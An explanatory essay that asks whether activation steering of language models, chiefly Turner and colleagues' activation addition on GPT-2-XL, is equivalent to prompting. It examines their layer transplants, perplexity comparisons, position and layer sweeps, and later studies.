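# Whether adding activation vectors to a language model is prompting in disguise

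## What a steering vector is and what "just prompting" could mean

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The usual way to control one is to write a better prompt, the text that the model continues. Another way, which takes more computation, is to train the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers it computes with. Activation steering leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a version that needs especially little computation. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the resulting internal states, and added it to the model's internal state while the model processed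 other text.

Because the difference comes from prompts, the method may be a roundabout form of prompting, with the model behaving as it would if someone had typed a few more words. Whether this is true depends on details of how these models process text.

### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Turner's group first tried the method on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. GPT-2-XL also works with an end-of-text marker at the front, so "I love dogs" becomes four tokens: the marker, "I", "love" and "dogs". The model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In GPT-2-XL, each embedding is a list of 1,600 numbers. From then on, the model works only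 with vectors, one per position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps in roughly this form, where x is the vector at one position:

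x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The running total is called the residual stream. The term and the picture owe much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and what a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. The value of the stream at a given layer and position is called an activation.

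After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

The feed-forward block handles each position separately, so all traffic between positions goes through attention. An attention block consists of several heads working side by side. At position i, a head scores the vectors at positions 1 to i for relevance, converts the scores into weights a(i,j) that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture to the stream at i:

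output at i = sum over j ≤ i of a(i,j) · x(j) · W

Here W is a matrix, fixed in training, that determines which part of x(j) the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token's stream to another's. The limit j ≤ i means that heads can move information from earlier positions to later ones, but never the reverse. So words placed in front of a text can influence the rest only through heads that copy information from those words' positions to later ones. The limit also means that the stream at the first position is the same whatever text follows.

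### The addition, step by step

Activation addition needs a contrast pair, two prompts that differ in the property to be steered. The person steering also picks a layer l, a coefficient c and the positions at which the addition starts. Writing h for the activations on the user's own prompt and a for the activations on the contrast pair, all just before layer l, the rule is

h becomes h + c · (a(prompt 1) − a(prompt 2))

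Turner and colleagues pad the shorter of the two prompts, usually with spaces, until both have the same number of tokens. They run the model on each prompt, record the residual stream before layer l, and subtract one recording from the other. They then multiply the difference by c, add the result to the stream before layer l as the model processes the user's prompt, and let the run continue as usual. None of this requires training. They mostly aligned the vector with the start of the user's prompt, and they give 15 as a typical upper limit for the size of c.

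The term "steering vector" is slightly loose, because there can be more than one vector. A contrast pair three tokens long yields three vectors, one per position, and each is added to the user's activations only at its own position. Later methods average over many pairs and add the same vector at every position after the user's prompt, which matters for the comparison with prompting.

The paper works an example with invented numbers, on the pretence that the residual stream holds a single number instead of 1,600. The user's prompt is "I love dogs". The steering prompt is "wedding", which with the marker in front gives two positions, and their values just before layer 6 are −10 and 36. With a coefficient of 1 the addition looks like this:

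| Just before layer 6 | marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Added | −10 | 36 | nothing | nothing |
| Steered run | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

The layers from 6 onwards then process the altered row as usual. In the illustration, the final value in the "dogs" column, from which the model predicts the next word, changes from 12 to 15, though nobody added anything in that column. The change can only have come through attention heads at "dogs" reading from the altered positions to its left.

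The −10 appears only because the example is simplified. It comes from the marker, which carries no information about weddings. The full method would subtract the activations on a blank prompt, making the marker's entry −10 − (−10) = 0, because text after the marker cannot affect the stream there. A real contrast pair therefore leaves the first position unchanged.

### Why it looks like prompting

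The wedding vector comes entirely from a run on the word "wedding", so it is reasonable to suspect that adding it is prompting in disguise. The researchers who devised the method gave another reason for suspicion when they described an ordinary prompt as an activation addition at layer 0 with coefficient +1. If the model starts with no prompt and with zeros at every position, we can embed the intended prompt in a separate run, record the embeddings and add them to the zeros. The rest of the computation is then numerically identical to an ordinary run on that prompt. In this sense activation addition generalises prompting, though the same researchers cautioned against interpreting most activation additions as prompts.

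An actual steering vector differs from that special case in every setting. It enters at a later layer, its coefficient may be 5 or 10, it includes a subtraction, and it is added at positions that already hold the user's words. No text prompt can do the same. Nobody can type three copies of "wedding" minus three spaces on top of the word "I", the example Turner and colleagues use to distinguish steering from prompting. I think this argument proves less than it seems to, because it concerns only what goes into the model.

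 It leaves open whether the later layers respond to this odd sum much as they would to some string of words.

The comparison also runs the other way. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as itself a kind of activation steering, one that applies a different intervention at each token. Take a text x, put extra words q in front of it, and compare the activations at each position i of the text in the two runs:

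d(i) = h(i) with q in front − h(i) without q

Adding a prompt to an input x changes the model's activations on x, and these changes capture the prompt's whole effect on how the model processes x. We can therefore describe any prompt as a set of activation differences. In this sense each method is a sort of the other, but that doesn't settle whether steering is "just prompting" until we specify what has to match between the two.

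### Two readings of the same vector

On the token-level reading, a steering vector makes the model behave as if particular words were in its context. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I love you because". If a strong "wedding" vector is added at the first word, the model may simply process "wedding love you because". This reading is appealing because it relies only on abilities the model already has. Training taught the model to respond to earlier words, and attention heads that pick up a word can also pick up the activations recorded from it.

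The structure of the residual stream lends the reading some support. Since the stream is a running sum, the original embeddings are still a component of anything recorded before layer l, and the steering vector splits into two parts:

c · (embedding of prompt 1 − embedding of prompt 2) + c · (difference in what the layers before l added)

In the blunt version of the token-level reading, the first part causes the whole effect. In a subtler version, the second part can also matter, and the claim is only that the end result resembles what happens when the model reads extra words.

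On the concept-level reading, the vector changes the strength of an abstract feature that the model uses, whatever words evoked it. Turner and colleagues favour the hypothesis that models represent features of their input as directions in activation space, and that the direction for love versus hate, for example, stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) defines such a direction as running between an ordered pair of values of a concept, such as from male to female or from English to Russian, but acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why steering works. This definition fits the use of subtraction to make the vector. "Love" and "Hate" are both short, capitalised words for a feeling at the start of a text, so subtracting the activations for one from those for the other should remove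 much of what they share. The reading also gives the coefficient a natural meaning, because a feature can vary in strength, while a word is either in the prompt or not.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sets out several requirements for naming a direction after a concept. A wedding feature, for example, would have to respond to weddings under many descriptions, including ones that never use the word. It would have to respond most strongly to weddings specifically, not to parties or churches in general, and it would have to play a causal part in how the model produces text about weddings. Successful steering provides evidence about the last requirement but almost none about the other two.

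The original work on activation addition gives much the same warning about its own vector: GPT-2-XL need not contain a "wedding" direction. The researchers observed only that certain additions reliably produced completions that seemed to them more about weddings, which they said could happen in many ways.

The readings are also compatible. A model that has just processed the word "wedding" presumably represents weddings more strongly too, so a prompt and a vector might both act on the same feature. The concept-level reading conflicts with "it is only prompting" only if the vector can change that feature in ways that a prompt cannot.

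### Four things the claim can mean

The mildest form of "it is only prompting" is that some prompt gives the same next-token probabilities as the vector does, across the texts one cares about. A vector that shifts those probabilities in a pattern no prompt reproduces would be a counterexample. A mismatch with one prompt is weaker evidence, because another prompt might still match. Turner and colleagues speculate about where a counterexample might be found. If a model imitates eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, but its training data contained no eloquent mathematics, there may be no prompt that elicits any, while an addition to the activations might engage both abilities at once.

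A stronger claim is that steering puts the model into an internal state that some text would also have produced. A steered activation that lies a measurable distance from every activation a prompt could produce would be evidence against this claim. If the activations entering layer l match at every position, the next-token prediction must match too, because the remaining layers compute it from those activations alone. But two quite different internal states can lead to the same prediction, so matching outputs don't establish that the internal states match.

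One can also claim that a steering vector affects the output by the same route as a prompt. A prompt occupies its own positions, which attention heads in every layer can read. A vector added before layer 6 takes up no new positions, and earlier layers have no access to it. From layer 6 on, the routes may well coincide. In the wedding example, the effect on "dogs" had to pass through attention, as a prompt's would. But when a method adds the vector at every position, including the one that produces the prediction, the effect can reach the prediction without attention. Evidence against a shared route would be a steering effect that persists after one blocks attention to the altered positions, or that depends on different heads from those that carry the prompt's effect.

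The remaining claim is that the vector holds no information beyond what the prompts carried. For a single contrast pair this is close to true by construction, since anyone with the model and the two prompts can recompute the vector exactly. The claim would be weaker if changing the layer or coefficient, with the prompts held fixed, selected between different behaviours, because part of the instruction would then have come from the person who chose those numbers. Even where the claim holds, it gives the sceptic little support. Turner and colleagues point out that telling a model to think "step-by-step" also gives it no new information about the task, and that people add the phrase because it changes how the model uses the information it has.

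## The 2023 tests of whether GPT-2-XL was only seeing extra words

Turner and colleagues, who devised activation addition, were also the first to test whether it was prompting in disguise. When they introduced the method in May 2023, they described two experiments on GPT-2-XL, which they later included in an appendix to their paper. In one, they recorded a vector at one depth of the model and added it at another, to find out which layers had supplied the useful part. In the other, they compared adding a "weddings" vector with typing the word "weddings" in front of the same sentences. The results count against the simplest token-level explanation, that a vector works only through the embeddings of its words, but it is doubtful that they count against anything more.

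### Moving "Anger" minus "Calm" between layers

The researchers took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" just before layer 20, multiplied it by 10, and added it at the same depth while GPT-2-XL continued a phrase such as "I think you're". The completions turned abusive. On the bluntest token-level reading, the raw embeddings still contained in this vector produce the anger by themselves, and layers 0 to 19 contributed nothing of importance:

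10 · (embedding of "Anger" − embedding of "Calm")

To test this, Turner and colleagues added that quantity by itself before layer 20. They also tried a vector recorded just before layer 2. Activations there are much smaller than at layer 20, so in another run they multiplied the layer-2 vector by about 2.9 to match the usual vector's length.

| Vector recorded before | Magnified? | Completions when added before layer 20 |
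|---|---|---|
| layer 20 | no | abusive |
| layer 0 (raw embeddings) | no | at most slightly angrier than normal |
| layer 2 | no | noticeably angrier, but swinging between insults and compliments |
| layer 2 | about 2.9 times | angrier again, still short of the layer-20 vector |

The researchers concluded that the vector's ability to make completions angry comes mostly from the processing in layers 0 to 19. If layers 2 to 19 only amplified a signal that was already there, magnifying the layer-2 vector by hand should have closed the gap, but it didn't. The researchers also tested whether any vector of similar size would have the same effect. A random vector as long as the unmultiplied "Anger" − "Calm" vector barely changed the completions. One ten times longer did change them (the model began to refer to Shrek with female pronouns), but they stayed about as coherent as before.

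These results don't distinguish steering from prompting, because a typed word goes through the same layers. When "Anger" is typed at the front of a text, layers 0 to 19 process it, and attention heads from layer 20 onwards read the resulting activations. The vector recorded at layer 20 consists of those activations minus the ones for "Calm". So if the vector acts like a typed word, the layer-20 recording should work and the raw embeddings should fail, which is what happened.

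The test may also have been unfair to the embeddings. GPT-2-XL's tokenizer splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er", and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m", so the raw-embedding vector was "Ang" minus "Cal" at one position and "er" minus "m" at the next. These fragments probably carry little of the meaning of anger until an attention head combines them, and combining them may be a good part of what layers 0 and 1 contributed. The word " weddings", with its leading space, is a single token, so its embedding would have made a fairer test, but the researchers didn't report trying it. They also didn't report scaling up the raw embeddings, although they had found that activations grow much larger between layers 0 and 2. The embeddings may have failed partly because the vector was too small.

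The measurement was weak, because the researchers judged how angry the completions were by reading them, with no counts or blind ratings for the transplants. The outcome also depended on a single word of the prompt. They ran the comparison on "I think you're a", and noted that without the final "a" neither the raw embeddings nor the layer-2 vector would have had much effect. The layer-20 vector worked either way. This difference supports their conclusion about the early layers, but it also means that the ranking in the table rests on one favourable prompt.

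### "Weddings" typed and "weddings" added

For the other experiment the researchers had numbers. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a summary of one to two pages on recent trends in the wedding industry, and for another on the shipping industry. They split both into sentences and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token, given the tokens before it))

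A lower figure means the text was more predictable to the model. They scored each sentence separately because most positions in a long text are far from the altered one, so averaging over the whole text would hide any damage.

In the steered condition, the researchers put a single space token in front of the sentence and added the vector " weddings" − " " at that position before layer 16, with a coefficient of 1. In the prompted condition, they put " weddings" in front of the sentence and left the model's activations alone. The results are perplexity ratios, meaning perplexity with the intervention divided by perplexity without it.

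| | Vector added | Word typed |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Shipping sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means roughly that a typical token became 14% more probable, and a ratio of 1.132 that it became 12% less probable. On wedding text the two interventions had nearly the same effect, and the gap of 0.015 is not worth interpreting when it comes from a few dozen sentences without error bars. On shipping text the typed word made the sentences harder to predict, while the vector barely changed their predictability.

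An unrelated opening word should raise the perplexity of the text that follows. A language model uses earlier words as evidence about later ones, and "weddings" is evidence that the text will not be about container freight. A bare noun before a complete sentence is also odd English, so the model may have predicted the rest of a phrase, such as "weddings and parties", or a list of keywords. Since the researchers measured each sentence alone, there was no earlier text to offset the word's effect. The higher perplexity is therefore mostly a reasonable response to misleading evidence, not a sign that the model was broken.

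The vector could make wedding words much more likely while barely lowering the probability of other words, because wedding words are so rare in shipping text. Probabilities must sum to one, so if "wedding" rises fiftyfold, from one chance in 100,000 to one in 2,000, all the other words together lose about a twentieth of one percent.

The researchers anticipated the complaint that nobody would write such a prompt. They agreed that a prompt engineer would write something like "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot", but said that someone seriously trying to steer the model would also use a better vector. They replied, fairly, that they were testing whether adding the vector is equivalent to adding a token, and that the results on the shipping sentences showed it is not.

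The set-up, however, has a feature that greatly narrows what the answer means. The vector was "weddings" minus a space, and the researchers added it on top of a space, once. Write a(word) for the activation of a word in the first position after the end-of-text marker, just before layer 16. The steered activation is then

a(" ") + 1 · (a(" weddings") − a(" ")) = a(" weddings")

The two spaces cancel because later text can't affect the stream at an earlier position. This leaves exactly the activation that the typed word has at that position and depth, so from layer 16 onwards the steered and prompted runs have the same vector there. The runs differ only because, in layers 0 to 15, attention heads processing the rest of the sentence had access to "weddings" in the prompted run and to a space in the steered run.

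The experiment thus compared a word that is present from the start with the same word introduced a third of the way up the model. Access to "weddings" in the upper 32 layers is apparently enough for the whole gain on wedding text, while the loss on shipping text depends on access in the lower 16. Perhaps the early heads track local patterns, such as which word usually follows which, and a stray noun disrupts them, but the experiment doesn't settle this. The result also shows that adding this vector doesn't give the same next-token probabilities as typing its word.

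But this result doesn't support the concept-level reading. At the altered position the model was in a state that ordinary text produces, so any change the vector made to the strength of a wedding feature there is one that a word could also have made. Injecting before layer 0 with the same arithmetic would have reproduced the typed word exactly. The researchers' sweep over layers is consistent with this, since injections before layer 9 raised perplexity on shipping text too.

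Several controls are missing. The most obvious is the written instruction, which the researchers suggested but did not test. It might also have worsened predictions on the shipping sentences, since it too misleads the model about what is coming, but we don't know by how much. The researchers also did not match the strength of the two interventions. At a coefficient of 1, the gains on wedding text were close, so it is unlikely that the vector did less harm on shipping text merely because it was weaker. But this compares only one setting of each intervention. One could vary the prompt, by using a heading, a full sentence or the word repeated three times, and plot the gain on wedding text against the loss on shipping text. A prompt that matched the vector on both measures would have removed the counterexample.

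The comparison also did not test coefficients other than 1, the feature of steering that a prompt most clearly cannot imitate. The researchers raised the coefficient in separate runs at layer 16, but without a typed word for comparison. They also tested the vector on descriptions of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread, where it behaved as it had on shipping, but again they reported no comparison with a typed word.

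### Injected words that came back out

The researchers also pointed to a few smaller clues in the sample completions, one of which involves capital letters. They added the difference between the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" before layer 24, with a coefficient of 10. The user's prompt described people flocking to see the "eiffel tower", in lower case. In the steered completions, these people went to the Vatican or to Florence, and the Florence completion contained "Eiffel Tower" with capitals. Since the capitalised name consists of different tokens, the researchers took this as evidence that attention heads were not simply copying injected tokens.

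The clue is very weak evidence. The unsteered model also capitalised the name in one of the three completions the researchers published. The two steering prompts are identical up to their last word, so the subtraction gives zero at every position before it, and no separate "Eiffel" or "Tower" was added to the model. The researchers added ten times the difference between the activations for "Rome" and "France", each processed at the end of a sentence about the tower, to the comma after "eiffel tower". A model that had just read "Rome" at that position might well continue with the Vatican, so if anything, the example fits the token-level reading.

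The "weddings" vector is better evidence against literal copying. On the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", it made the singular "wedding" the most probable next token and raised the probability of the first fragment of "bridal" more than tenfold. A head that only copied the injected token would have raised the probability of the plural. But an ordinary prompt containing "weddings" would presumably make "wedding" and "bridal" more likely too, so the vector could still be acting as an extra word whose meaning the model has processed.

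There is also evidence on the other side, since a phrase used to build one vector reappeared in the output. The researchers built the vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and added it before layer 20 with a coefficient of 4. The prompt was "I went up to my friend and said". In one steered completion the speaker is "going to talk about weddings a lot in this book", and another completion has nearly the same wording. The researchers were puzzled because they had assumed that the heads that handle individual words sit in the early layers, and because raw embeddings make up only a small part of the residual stream by layer 20.

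The way the two prompts line up makes it less mysterious:

| Position after the marker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | I | talk | about | weddings | constantly |
| Subtracted | I | do | not | talk | about |

Subtraction is supposed to remove what the prompts share, but the extra words "do not" shift the rest of the second prompt two positions later, so the shared words after them did not cancel. So "talk", "about" and "weddings" entered the model in order, at adjacent positions and four times their usual strength. If the later layers can still recover individual words from processed activations, the model should output the phrase, as it did. Alternatively, the model may have represented the idea of talking about weddings and put it into the obvious English words. Three common words are too few to decide between these explanations.

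Other samples give similar evidence. Turner and colleagues show a vector made from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus the same sentence without "NEVER", applied to a prompt about a rock flying towards a child. The steered model avoids the injury that the unsteered model describes, but it does so with words from the vector's source sentence, writing that the rock "was never talked about" and going on about people not talking.

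A failed attempt to make GPT-2-XL write in French is more telling. The researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector that would do this, and one candidate was "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is". The steered model continued in English, writing about an animal called an "appelle". This might happen if the model were interpreting an unfamiliar word in its context, but it is hard to see how strengthening an abstract feature for French would cause it.

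Letter case also affected the results. "Anger" − "Calm" worked well at a coefficient of 10, but the same words in lower case had little impact, even though the researchers checked that the vector was of comparable length. If each pair simply picked out a direction from calm to anger, one would expect both to work. Proving that the vectors act as prompts would still require showing that typing "Anger" before a text makes GPT-2-XL's output angrier and typing "anger" does not, and the researchers reported no such comparison.

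The last of these clues is a failure that at first seems to show a difference between vectors and prompts. The researchers tried to give the model a conditional instruction by building a vector from "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH" minus "I can say goose". They added it before layer 10 with a coefficient of 7. The user's prompt was about the many birds in New York City's parks, "especially geese". The output was close to gibberish, and the researchers concluded that they could get a model to mention a vector's content but could not yet make it follow conditional instructions this way.

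The two methods would differ in an important way if prompts could carry conditional instructions and vectors could not, but the goose trial is not evidence for or against that difference. The researchers did not report giving GPT-2-XL the goose instruction as an ordinary prompt, and the model could easily have failed there too, because it is small and was not trained to follow instructions. The condition in the instruction was also never met, since the user's prompt contains "geese" but not "goose", and the published completion contains neither word.

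### "Love" with and without "Hate"

Besides their experiments, Turner and colleagues rely on the argument that nobody can multiply or subtract typed words. This argument helps explain steering only if the subtraction and weighting contribute to the effect, and there is little evidence that the subtraction does.

In the researchers' experience, paired vectors worked better than single ones. They reported that adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate" kept the model more coherent than adding "Love" alone, and that even subtracting a space helped. With "Love" alone, for example, the model continued "I hate you because" with insults.

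That example changes more than one thing. Their successful "Love" − "Hate" vector was added before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. They first gave the settings of the failed "Love" vector as layer 6 and a coefficient of 10. The table of failures in the paper by Turner and colleagues lists layer 10 and a coefficient of 3 for what appears to be the same demonstration. Neither version matches the pair on both settings, so the insults may be due to the missing subtraction, the layer or the coefficient. The researchers' general experience with pairs is still some evidence, though they gave no figures for it.

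Subtraction may help by removing a component common to all text, a possibility the researchers mention in passing. Activations on any prompt presumably include a part that has little to do with the content, and adding five or ten times that part could disrupt the model. Subtracting "Hate" would remove it, but so would subtracting a space, which fits the report that a space helps. In that case, the steering comes from "Love" as the model normally processes it, which would support the view that steering is prompting in disguise. But if subtracting "Hate" makes the output more loving than subtracting a space does, the vector contains something that no added word supplies. Blind raters could test this by comparing outputs from "Love" − " " and "Love" − "Hate" at the same layer and coefficient, but the researchers reported no such comparison.

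The weighting is harder to reconcile with the view that the model is only seeing extra words, because a word in a prompt has no coefficient, and typing it five times is different from multiplying its activations by five. But the model may still treat the weighted activations as words. Turner and colleagues describe activation additions as generalising prompts "by allowing weights on token embeddings", and someone who holds the extra-words view could accept that description.

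Turner also considered that a language model might be able to process several prompts laid on top of one another. In December 2024 he recalled that the early results had hinted at this. He had dropped the idea in 2023 because it seemed finicky and hard to test. If the idea is right, "wedding" added on top of "I" acts as a second word in the same position, even though nobody could type it there. The argument from weights and subtraction doesn't rule this out, because it only addresses what a person can type and not how the model processes its input.

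### From the first write-up to the paper

The researchers stated their conclusion less confidently in the paper than in their first account. In May 2023 they said flatly that activation addition is not equivalent to injecting extra tokens, and called the perplexity comparison strong evidence that it differs from prepending them. In the paper's appendix on whether the method is "just a subtle kind of prompt engineering", Turner and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that it uses some other mechanism, "at least in part", and elsewhere they call the experiments "suggestive". The milder wording is better, although in the main text they still argue that the method works above the level of tokens.

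The paper keeps the transplants from layers 0 and 2 but leaves out the magnified one. This omission matters because readers can then attribute the layer-2 vector's weakness to its size, and the paper notes that early activations are much smaller than later ones.

The paper replaced the two GPT-4 summaries in its main perplexity experiment with a sample of 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Half of the documents contained wedding-related words. The typed-word results in the appendix, however, are almost certainly the original figures from the GPT-4 summaries, so the comparison with prompting still rests on a few dozen sentences. The appendix introduces the typed-word test as a repeat of the experiment "from above", which suggests the large sample, but all four ratios match the original ones to three decimal places.

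A later version of the paper added a comparison with prompting on a practical task. Turner and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, had the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model continue them, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity rater. They took the prompting result from earlier work by Pei and colleagues.

| OPT | Toxicity (lower is better) | Disfluency (lower is better) | Relevance (higher is better) |
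|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| Prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| Activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |

Prompting did worse than no intervention on all three measures. The prompt made the model more toxic and much less fluent, so it was an easy baseline to beat, and later studies compared steering with stronger prompts. The comparison gives a reason to prefer activation addition to that prompt on OPT, but unlike the 2023 experiments, it doesn't test whether the vector acts like extra words. A vector that imitated a better prompt could have produced the same scores.

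## How the layer, position and strength of the injection change the effect

The test that compared an added "weddings" vector with the typed word used one layer (16), one position (the first) and one strength (a coefficient of 1). Of these three, someone typing a word can choose only the position. If changing the layer or the strength changes what kind of effect the vector has, and not only how large the effect is, the vector is harder to describe as a few extra words.

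The two readings suggest a rough picture of depth. Near the input, the stream at each position is still mostly the embedding of a word, so a vector added there should act like a word. By the middle layers the model has worked out more of what the text means, so on the concept-level reading a vector should do best there. Near the output, few layers remain to interpret it. Suppose someone adds a vector v after the last layer, at the position from which the model predicts the next token. Writing u(t) for token t's entry in the unembedding matrix, and ignoring a final normalisation, its score becomes

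score(t) = u(t) · h + c · u(t) · v

The second term is the same whatever the text. Such a vector simply favours some output words over others, which fits neither reading.

A sweep over layers can't show on its own whether adding activation vectors is prompting in disguise. An effect that peaks in the middle layers is also consistent with the subtler token-level reading, in which later layers treat a processed vector like a processed word.

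### Sweeping GPT-2-XL from layer 0 to layer 47

The original activation addition paper tested the "weddings" vector before each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, using the same sentences GPT-4 wrote about weddings and shipping.

| Vector added before | Wedding sentences | Shipping sentences |
|---|---|---|
| layer 0 | no easier to predict | harder to predict |
| layers 1 to 8 | easier | harder |
| layers 10 to 17 | easier | about the same |
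| the last layers | about the same | about the same |

The layer-0 result is odd, because typing the word had brought the perplexity ratio on wedding text down to 0.890. The set-ups differed, however. For the comparison with typing, the researchers put a space in front of each sentence and added the vector there. In the sweep they had no such space, so the vector landed on the sentence's own first word:

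embedding of the first word + embedding of " weddings" − embedding of " "

The model thus received two words blended in one position, and the blend did not help it predict wedding text. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model reads superimposed words, since the blend at layer 0 consists only of words. But the blend also garbles the sentence's first word, which may have cancelled a gain. Although the researchers left the altered position out of the score, the model's predictions of later words still depend on it.

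Between layers 1 and 8, the vector behaved much as the typed word had, improving predictions on wedding text and worsening them on shipping text. The harm disappeared only from about layer 10 onward. The researchers also varied the coefficient from −1 to 4 at layers 6 and 16. At layer 6, a larger coefficient lowered perplexity on wedding text but sharply raised it on shipping text. At layer 16, the improvement on wedding text increased until the coefficient reached 3, without harm to shipping text. Beyond 3, the model's predictions began to deteriorate.

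Subtracting the vector at layer 16 did not make wedding text less predictable, although we would expect it to if the vector moved a wedding feature up and down. This is only weak evidence against the concept-level reading, because the researchers tried no coefficient below −1, and the activations at the first word of a sentence usually contain little about weddings to remove.

They repeated the sweep with " worst" − " " on 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive Yelp reviews of a single buffet restaurant in Las Vegas. At nearly every layer, the vector favoured negative reviews over neutral ones, and neutral over positive. Early injections again raised perplexity, late ones had little effect, and layers 6 to 18 worked best. But from about layer 5, the vector made all three kinds of review more predictable, even the positive ones, which a direction for negative opinion should not do. Perhaps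 "worst" also suggests that the text is a review, as it would to a reader who saw the word at the top of a page.

The lack of effect in the last layers is easier to explain, and it doesn't test the prediction about output words. The vector was added at the first position, so it could affect the rest of the sentence only through attention heads after the injection point. If it is added just before layer 45, only three layers of heads can still use it, and they may draw little on the first word. *Line of Sight* (2025) provides direct evidence of this in models that process images as well as text. Vectors added at the image positions had less effect in later layers. Setting all the image positions to zero after layer 12 barely changed the coherence of the output, because the model had already moved the information it needed to other positions.

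### Conspiracies, French and capital letters

Before they ran the sweeps, the GPT-2-XL researchers had come to use later layers for edits they considered more "conceptual". They added "Love" − "Hate" before layer 6, but chose layer 23 for "Bush did 9/11 because" minus spaces. With that second vector, the model completed "Barack Obama was born in" with a secret CIA prison. The published completion mentioned neither Bush nor 9/11, so the effect looks more like a change of outlook than a copied phrase. However, a conspiracy theory at the start of the prompt might have had the same effect. The division between early and late layers was also a working habit with many exceptions. The researchers added a vector meant to make the model a Christian evangelist at layer 6, and added the "talk about weddings" vector, which made the model repeat that phrase, at layer 20.

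The researchers may have failed to make the model write French partly because they injected the vector too early. They added the "Je m'appelle" vector, which led the model to write about an animal called an "appelle", before layer 6. That is an eighth of the way up the model, where vectors should act like words according to the rough picture. They published no other attempt, so it's unclear whether they tried the same pair at a later layer.

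The later paper *Steer Like the LLM* steers the language of a reply from higher layers, adding the vectors for German, Arabic, Persian or Gujarati between half and two-thirds of the way up four chat models. For writing entirely in capitals, it adds the vectors at layer 27 of 32 in Phi-3-mini, 29 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9b. That order makes sense if the choice of language is settled before the spelling of each word, but Gemma-2-2b, with capitals at layer 12 of 26, doesn't fit this order. Many of the other settings are exactly at the halfway layer, which looks more like a default than the result of a search.

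Steering towards single words is a more direct test. If early vectors act as words and middle ones as concepts, it should work best near the input. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) instead found that steering towards a target word in a task based on Hangman worked best at layer 9 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Qwen model, and got worse towards both the input and the output. The paper attributes this to the model's representation of a word's meaning taking shape only at mid-depth. The result weakens the prediction, but as with the "Anger" transplants, it does not show that a vector is unlike a prompt, because a typed word also passes through the early layers.

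Steering may also fail at a layer where a concept is easy to detect, because later layers may not respond to the change. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and then steer at the layer where it scores best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested this practice in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding an emotion vector at the probe's best layer had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding vectors at several middle-to-late layers had an effect about 26 times stronger. Some of that gap must come from using several layers instead of one, but the layers where steering worked were in a similar range in all three models, about 50% to 75% of the way through.

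### "Party", "ceremony", "dress"

The GPT-2-XL researchers also varied a vector's position in the prompt. They added " wedding" − " " before layer 6, with a coefficient of 1, at the front, middle or end of "I went up to my friend and said", and generated 100 completions for each placement. The completions contained an average of 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words respectively. The researchers gave no error bars, so these differences could be due to chance. The placements differed more clearly in coherence. The text still made sense with the vector at the front or in the middle, but with the vector at the end, it was often incoherent where the prompt met the completion.

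To see why, the researchers looked at the model's predictions after "said", with the vector added at that word and a coefficient of 4. The five most probable next tokens were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". None of these makes sense after "said", but a reader of the write-up noticed that they are very likely after "wedding". The model was predicting as if the prompt had ended in "wedding".

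This may be the best evidence in the early work for the token-level reading. If the vector had only strengthened the idea of weddings, the model would probably have opened a quotation, as it normally does after "said", and then had the speaker mention a marriage. The researchers guessed that changing the last position leaves the model no time to recover. But if they meant too few layers remained, 42 of the 48 still had to run after the injection. It seems more likely that the vector at layer 6 still identifies a particular word, and that the model uses this information to choose what comes next.

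The same thing probably happens when the vector is at the front, but it does no visible harm there because a strange prediction at the first word never reaches the output. The model predicts a word at every position, and the program samples only from the last one, since the prompt already supplies the earlier words.

Other researchers steer at the last position without making the text incoherent, but at a higher layer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds a concept vector at the final token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and cites earlier work suggesting that this placement has the most influence on meaning. Unlike the method of Turner and colleagues, other methods add the same vector at every position, so it can affect the next word even from the last layer.

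### A last-layer vector that amounts to the word "To"

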